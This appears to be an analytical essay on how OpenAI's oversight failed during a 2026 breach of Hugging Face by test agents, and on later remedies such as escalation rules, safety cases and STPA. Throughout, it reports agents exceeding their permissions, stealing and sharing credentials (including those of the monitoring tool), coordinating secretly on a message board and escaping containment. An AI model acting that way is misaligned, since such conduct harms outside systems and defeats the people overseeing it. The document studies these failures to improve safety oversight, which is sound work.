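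This is the best documented of the explanations, because OpenAI admitted the gap and tried to measure its effect. The company switched off some safeguards during these tests because it wanted to know what the models could do at full strength, and a filter that blocks hacking would have spoiled the measurement. But a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff could have run without changing the scores.

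The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had drawn on its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring it used to review the models' behaviour. A later Fortune article (2026) expressed doubt that this kind of monitoring is a very effective defence, citing Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He noted that these agents had reasoned and communicated in natural language, which future agents might not do.

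A day's warning would also have helped only if somebody had used it to stop the tests. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the company had an alert and a correct explanation of its cause, but the run continued. Missing monitors can explain why nobody noticed between 8 and 13 July that the agents were sharing stolen credentials and planning their next steps in writing, but they do much less to explain the earlier decisions.

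### Pressure to release on time

The New York Times reported on 29 September that, months before the breach, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, no further security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the opening of the Times story.

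The Times had seen messages between them, so this is stronger evidence than a recollection after the event. If the story is right, employees had identified the lack of monitoring and told people with the authority to fix it, who put the schedule first. In that case, the gap wasn't one that two teams had overlooked because it fell between them.

Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, concluded that OpenAI should replace its management, but the evidence concerns only the monitoring of tests in general. It does not show that the on-call staff of 27 June were thinking about a release date. Haste could explain why testing resumed on 7 July, but the responders could equally have believed that their repair had worked. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the breach, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, also took part.

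David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, made a broader criticism when he resigned. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he cited the Hugging Face breach and argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". His argument would apply even without a deadline, because problems have to occur before a company can improve its safeguards in response to them.

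The three explanations are most useful for different dates. Divided knowledge best explains the events of 5 July, when capable responders repaired the service without knowing what the agents had been using it for. The lack of monitors explains why there were no alerts during the breach, and commercial pressure is the best available reason for that lack. None of the three fully explains why, on 27 June, people who had most of the relevant facts misjudged them.

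In the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it changed "could" to "should". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than OpenAI did. An earlier response might not have been enough, since the company did respond on 5 July and the breach began six days later.

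### Rules for stopping a run

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In August it announced that it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The behaviours that call for escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary, both of which staff had seen by late June. A named person would also have to approve a restart like the one on 7 July, though this would help little if that person did not know about the message board.

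The most specific change is that OpenAI now pages safety, security and research staff at any hour when its monitors raise a severe alert, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It also has a separate target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including, as The Next Web pointed out, credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

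Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, doubt is enough to pause, and those who want to continue must show that it is safe. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers were instead expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

The rule might have changed the decision of 27 June, depending on how OpenAI graded the alert. The activity was real and the staff knew its cause, so they could not have called it a false positive. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and suspicious network activity during a hacking test might not have qualified. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels in August, and much of the protocol's value will depend on them, just as the protection built into MCAS depended on Boeing's rating.

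The company also required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more powerful Astra models, it required monitoring whenever they use tools. It paused some training of models meant for release while it strengthened its security. It was building a way to end tests automatically if paged staff did not answer, and it eventually wanted severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

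In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that connects every research job in which a model generates output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, the models' output stops too. This fills a gap, since responders in July had no single tool for finding and stopping every run of a test. It would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff decided then not to stop anything.

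When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response before the breach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers containment, monitoring, incident response and disclosure. By then, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the breach. The three wrote to its safety committees in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that staff need well-defined procedures and the freedom to raise concerns without fear, and that the dismissals had left their former colleagues afraid to speak.

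The three had an obvious grievance. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and they deny being the source of a press leak. But their point about fear applies directly to the new protocol. The first warning, in late May, came from a team that had noticed something odd, and a rule requiring such a team to escalate works only if its members feel safe doing so.

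## Ways of dividing AI oversight, and what each leaves unexamined

OpenAI's new protocol applies once staff have noticed something wrong. Before then, the company relies on specialists who assess what a model could do, and it divides their work by type of harm. The current categories come from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

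| Category | What it covers | How OpenAI rates it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helping people carry out large, sophisticated cyberattacks | Three tiers |
| CBRN | Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Three tiers, mainly for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour, for example to interfere in an election | No tiers yet |
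| Loss of control | People being unable to direct, change or shut down a model reliably | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

The cyber tiers range from models that give about as much help as public sources do to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI reviews the tier in each category, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It describes this as a holistic judgement, but the framework has no tier for a combination of categories.

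Other companies have used similar divisions. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that all three set conditions for halting development and planned to test models during training, before release and afterwards. The categories differed somewhat. In their 2025 policies, Google DeepMind also covered harmful manipulation, while Anthropic had formal thresholds only for CBRN weapons and AI that can do AI research.

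Aircraft reviewers each examine one part of the machine, so a danger can lie between two parts. With AI, a single model can cause all four kinds of harm, and the danger can come from two of them combined. Suppose a model is fairly good at both finding software flaws and winning people's trust. The cyber team tests it against computers and finds it below the threshold. The manipulation team tests it on political messages and finds little effect. A criminal could still use the model to talk an employee out of a password and then to explore the company's network, a combination neither team tested.

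The four categories in OpenAI's framework make six pairs, three of which include harmful manipulation. OpenAI thinks it can handle manipulation better by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. The breach of Hugging Face combined cyber offence with loss of control. The loss of control category nominally covers that combination, because OpenAI defines it to include autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. But the framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

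Dividing oversight by type of harm also leaves the parts of the system without reviewers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployed AI system includes its data, filters, user interface and staff as well as the model. Benchmarks for safety or bias test only the model, so a good score does not show how the whole system will behave.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

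At OpenAI, a single team, Preparedness, assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded it at the end of July 2026 and gave biological and cyber risk to separate senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's reply on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

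In both accounts, the work is divided by subject under different leaders. They differ on whether a team still exists, but this matters less here than whether anyone has the time and the duty to examine two subjects together. Jain could do this or assign someone to do it, but a reporting line isn't evidence that it happens.

The Next Web gave a reasonable case both for placing specialists beside the engineers and for keeping a central team. Specialists who work beside the engineers know the models better, and a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, much as Hallman's memo sat in Plant Integration. But a central team gives regulators and staff somebody to hold to account. Neither argument depends on the team's name or settles how much power the team should have.

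### A reviewer who can stop the work

OpenAI has a body that looks across subjects, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members lead different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In September 2026 OpenAI published stronger guidelines for large reinforcement learning runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team writes an argument that the run is safe. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the result, and any of them can veto the run.

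The dissent report is the part most likely to uncover a neglected interaction, because its author's job is to look for what the argument leaves out. It also creates a record. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar process, in which objections and answers are put in writing and objections can be escalated without going through the managers who are under pressure to deliver.

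The value of a veto is harder to assess, because a veto is useful only to someone who knows about the danger and has time to think about it. Boisjoly at Thiokol, and perhaps the testers of GPT-4o, saw a danger but could not stop the work, so giving them a veto might have helped. But Plant Integration had the authority to settle the question about the emergency pumps and never answered it, and Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor.

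The obvious drawback of a veto is delay, which affects the people who hold it, since a research vice president who stops a run also delays their own department's project. Barkett and colleagues argue that someone outside the management chain that wants to ship should have the power to halt. OpenAI's guidelines instead make the leaders of a run answerable for its safety in their performance reviews. This helps only if the company penalises a bad safety argument as heavily as a late model.

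People may also be slow to use the power they have. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This delay was less than half that of 19 July but far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for doubt about its most severe alerts, though the company may have graded this alert lower.

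### Overlapping remits

A company can also give two reviewers some of the same ground, hoping that one will notice what falls outside the other's remit. Doing this blindly is expensive. In the hypothetical system of 100 parts, ten reviewers with ten parts each left 91 per cent of pairs split between reviewers. If the company hires ten more and divides the same parts among them so that each takes one part from every existing group, they cover another 450 pairs. Even with twice the staff, no single reviewer covers both parts in 4,050 of the 4,950 pairs, or 82 per cent.

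Overlap takes less extra effort where oversight is already divided in a second way for other reasons. By November OpenAI was also sorting its safeguards into four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. It relied mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own behaviour and automated filters once staff used a model for ordinary work or the public had access. The people who run the monitors therefore see hacking and attempts to escape control in the same records, even if different teams assess those two risks before release.

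Outside assessors can provide overlap too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had named four areas for them to work on and set seven principles, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw. The choice of areas is more concerning, because assessors who accept the company's boundaries may miss the same combinations as its own staff. Barkett and colleagues want assessors who can get access without the developer's cooperation and whose funding comes from other sources.

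Overlap between reviewers can also make each one less careful. Weeks, for example, relied on an earlier committee's review when signing the waiver for the shuttle's joint.

The usual way of calculating risk makes additional checks look better than they are. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from the standard expression

*R* = {⟨*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⟩},

in which each accident scenario *s* has a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*. Their example is a station that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system warns the control room if leaking gas is likely to reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Engineers add a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Missed warnings become less likely, so *f* falls, and the calculation shows nothing but gain. It has no term for an operator who now has more signals to interpret, or who trusts the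 AI too much because something else is checking it.

Flehmig and colleagues add a factor for how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together. It ranges from just above 0 to 2, and values above 1 increase the risk. If the new devices were expected to cut accidents by 30 per cent but raised the factor from 1 to 1.5, simply multiplying the two would give 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, slightly worse than before. Flehmig and colleagues give no formula for calculating the factor from measurements, so reviewers cannot yet use it to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth adding.

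### Safety cases and renewed review

Overlapping reviews still go out of date when the model changes. OpenAI's framework calls for an updated report on a model covered by EU law if the reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold, for example after more training, a new connection to OpenAI's other systems or a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due, except when the model's abilities have not materially changed, the model is similarly safe or safer, or a more capable model is less than a month away. A company that releases models in quick succession could use the last exception often.

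The weakness of requiring a review when a system changes "materially" is that somebody must first recognise that the change matters. Boeing's engineers, for example, thought the redesigned MCAS was a modest extension of the old one.

A safety case can make this judgement easier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that sets out an organised case, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. Because the argument must state its assumptions, a reviewer can check each change against them. If a safety case for an agent assumes that the agent has no internet access, giving it a web browser invalidates the case, even if the change looks small to the engineer who makes it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026)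 also ties a safety case to deployment in a given context, so approval for one use does not carry over to another.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September guidelines, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company admitted that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability. Under the guidelines, a safety case should include arguments about how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the company contains the model, and how well it monitors the model. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and again before release. 日本時事新聞 reported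 that this review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

A safety case with one chapter each on training, containment and monitoring can still lose the links between chapters, as Simon warned of outlines. OpenAI argues that if one layer fails, the others will prevent or limit the harm. This holds only if no single event can disable two layers at once. In July the agents escaped from a test that OpenAI was running without its monitors, so neither containment nor monitoring was working. A good safety case would have to argue directly that this cannot happen, and someone who knows both layers would have to write that part.

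Repeated review is also expensive, and staff who face a full review for every change have a reason to describe their changes as minor.

### Fewer connections and more slack

Reviewers have less to examine if engineers remove connections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company did this after the breach. It halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each one to decide which could safely resume. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing access rights, and isolated risky work so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet.

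Shared services matter because they connect everything that uses them. Agents with no shared service or other link can't affect each other. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If that many agents can all write to one service, there are 49,995,000 pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2) in which one agent could affect another.

OpenAI also added slack by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. The company wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

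The evidence that this makes AI safer comes mostly from other kinds of network. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) draw on studies of how damage to a few points in a network can spread, as when a power cut brings down the internet and causes further power cuts. They infer that AI systems in closed environments, or with few links to other systems, probably pose less severe risks. That seems right, and the July breach is consistent with it.

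Isolation protects research much better than it protects ordinary use, because people want AI agents for the systems they can access. Once OpenAI's staff start using a new model for their own work, for example, it has access to the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Engineers may also neglect the few links that remain, as Pratt & Whitney's engineers did with the links between modular systems. The leak of 20 September went through a network service that the supposedly isolated training environment still used.

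### STPA, step by step

None of these arrangements tells a reviewer which interactions to look for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed from her view of accidents, is a procedure for finding them. It looks at who or what controls each process, and asks how that control could become unsafe even if every part works. An analyst might apply it to a company that tests AI agents in a closed environment:

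1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is damage to other people's computer systems, and the hazardous condition is an agent acting on those systems without permission.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Managers set the schedule, responders can pause a test, and the test platform starts and stops the agents. Alerts and records travel back up.
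3. Take each order in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA uses the same four possibilities every time.
4. For each unsafe order, work out why somebody might give it, or fail to give it.

For the order "pause the test", the third step gives:

| How the order could be unsafe | In this example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Responders see an alert and let the test continue |
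| Giving it causes harm | The pause also deletes records that investigators need |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Responders pause the test after the agents have reached outside systems |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff restart the test before they know why the agents got out |

In the fourth step, the analyst has to look across the boundaries between teams. Responders might let the test continue because an alert about hacking looks normal during a hacking test, because nobody has told them that the agents can message one another, or because a manager has said the schedule cannot slip. These causes involve security, model behaviour and management, and none of them involves broken equipment.

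Three of the four rows resemble what happened at OpenAI on 27 June, 19 July and 7 July. The resemblance makes the method look better than it deserves, because the example was written after the events. An analyst in May 2026 could have filled in the table without predicting the agents' message board, because the four possibilities apply to any order. The diagram is more likely to miss something like this, because nobody had planned the message board and a diagram of how the company meant its tests to work would have left it out.

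*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) evaluates the method for advanced AI and finds that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. At the time, none of the leading companies described in detail a structured way of finding hazards. Mylius recommends STPA as a supplement to capability thresholds, model tests and emergency procedures, and as a way to check what they cover. Finding more causes does not show that a company would have fewer accidents. As Flehmig and colleagues note, researchers have used STPA to identify hazards but not to calculate how serious each one is, so a reviewer with a list of several hundred must still decide which to examine first.

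### AI systems that look for interactions

Checking the four possibilities in STPA is repetitive, which makes it suitable for a machine. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis and leave less for human experts. A model can run the same checks on every arrow in a diagram, which a person would find tedious. It may also have enough knowledge of both security and machine learning to identify how one affects the other, a combination that is hard to find in a human reviewer.

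OpenAI already uses its models for part of this work. According to 日本時事新聞, groups of its strongest models continually try to break out of the company's containment so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find. For monitoring, lightweight detectors check everything a model generates and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

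The main objection is that the models may all miss the same hazards. Kolt and colleagues point out that failures in systems built on the same underlying model may be correlated, and that using AI to evaluate AI could create feedback loops. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 hazards and a model misses 20 of them. If a second model misses 20 at random, only about four escape both. But if ten of the hazards are invisible to every copy of a model, and each copy misses ten of the other 90 at random, two copies together miss about 11, and a thousand copies still miss the ten that none can see.

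Using models from different companies would help if they miss different problems, though they are trained on much of the same text. People could also check a random sample of the interactions the models passed as harmless, to estimate roughly how many harmful ones the models miss. Kolt and colleagues accept that human oversight alone may be too slow for very widely used AI systems, and that automated checks may become necessary despite their faults.

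### How long the joint checks take

Suppose the specialist review of a new model takes 400 hours of work. A company divides it equally among *k* reviewers, each responsible for one field, who work at the same time. One integrating reviewer then spends four hours on each pair of fields. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the elapsed time in working hours is

400/*k* + 2*k*(*k* − 1).

Adding reviewers shortens the specialist stage but lengthens the joint one. The table also shows that the joint stage is faster if the integrating reviewer knows in advance that only a fifth of the pairs matter, or if the specialists meet two at a time, with as many meetings as possible running in parallel.

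| Reviewers | Pairs of fields | One person checks every pair | One person checks a fifth of the pairs | Specialists check every pair in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 hours | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 120 hours | 88 hours | 100 hours |
| 10 | 45 | 220 hours | 76 hours | 76 hours |
| 20 | 190 | 780 hours | 172 hours | 96 hours |

When one person checks every pair, five reviewers finish fastest, and twenty take almost twice as long as a single reviewer who does everything. Ten reviewers become faster than five if four-fifths of the pairs are skipped or if the meetings run in parallel. Skipping pairs is safe only if someone can tell which ones matter, and the engine study found that engineers were poor at judging this between systems. Parallel meetings need two people for every check, so with twenty reviewers they take 1,520 hours of staff time, nearly four times as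 much as the specialist work.

A 120-hour review takes three weeks at 40 hours a week. If the company changes the model every two weeks and reviews all of it each time, each review will finish after the version it covers has been replaced. The company can change the model less often, review less, or find a quicker way to review.

AI could shorten the specialist stage, but this alone would save less time than one might expect. If AI tools cut the 400 hours of specialist work to 40, five reviewers would need 8 hours for that work and another 40 for joint checks, or 48 in total. The best number of reviewers would fall to two, who would finish in 24 hours. Faster specialist work is therefore a reason to have fewer specialties, and an AI system that knows several fields might make that possible. The danger of shared blind spots would then be greater, since one system would be doing work that several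 people used to do separately.

The figures leave out combinations of three fields, and there are 120 of these with ten reviewers. They are also based on the assumption that a joint check never makes a specialist start over, although the most useful checks would.

### Whether AI companies repeat the pattern

All these arrangements depend on a company acting on what its reviewers find. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to drift towards failure even if they complete every safety process. They use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX to illustrate four mechanisms: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, structural secrecy, and the gradual loss of independent oversight.

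Barkett and colleagues find each of these problems in AI development. Competition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow down. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people come to trust both the model and the tests. Safety researchers, product teams and leaders work in separate parts of the company and receive different information. The companies write, carry out and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing's engineers approved Boeing's work. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of models, whatever happened with the last one, and further evidence before a model moves to the next stage of release.

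The argument about burden of proof is well supported, since it describes both Thiokol's teleconference and the decision by OpenAI's responders on 27 June 2026 to let a test continue. Kroll and colleagues reach a related conclusion. They argue that such disasters come from dangers that people knew about but, for organisational, political and economic reasons, did not act on, rather than from interactions that nobody could have foreseen. If that is generally true, a better search for interactions would add to a list of known dangers that managers were already neglecting.

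The historical cases are less alike than Barkett and colleagues suggest. They write that in all three, people raised concerns and the organisation overruled them through its proper processes. But nobody at Babcock and Wilcox overruled Dunn, and MCAS was too new to have a safe record. "Normalization of deviance" describes the shuttle's seals well but becomes vague when applied to Dunn's unanswered memo and the bad assumption about pilots behind MCAS.

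Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. Engineers can measure O-ring erosion, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies also employ many people who study these risks and publish openly about them, which NASA and Boeing did not do to the same extent. The evidence from AI companies, such as resignations and revised safety policies, is consistent with drift but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

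They suggest distinguishing a company that is learning from one that is drifting by whether its safety policies change in response to new information about safety or to its competitors. OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 shows some of both. It tightened its rules in August after the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest category of cyber risk. But a few weeks earlier, according to the Financial Times, it had split up Preparedness in what it called streamlining, ahead of an expected stock market listing.
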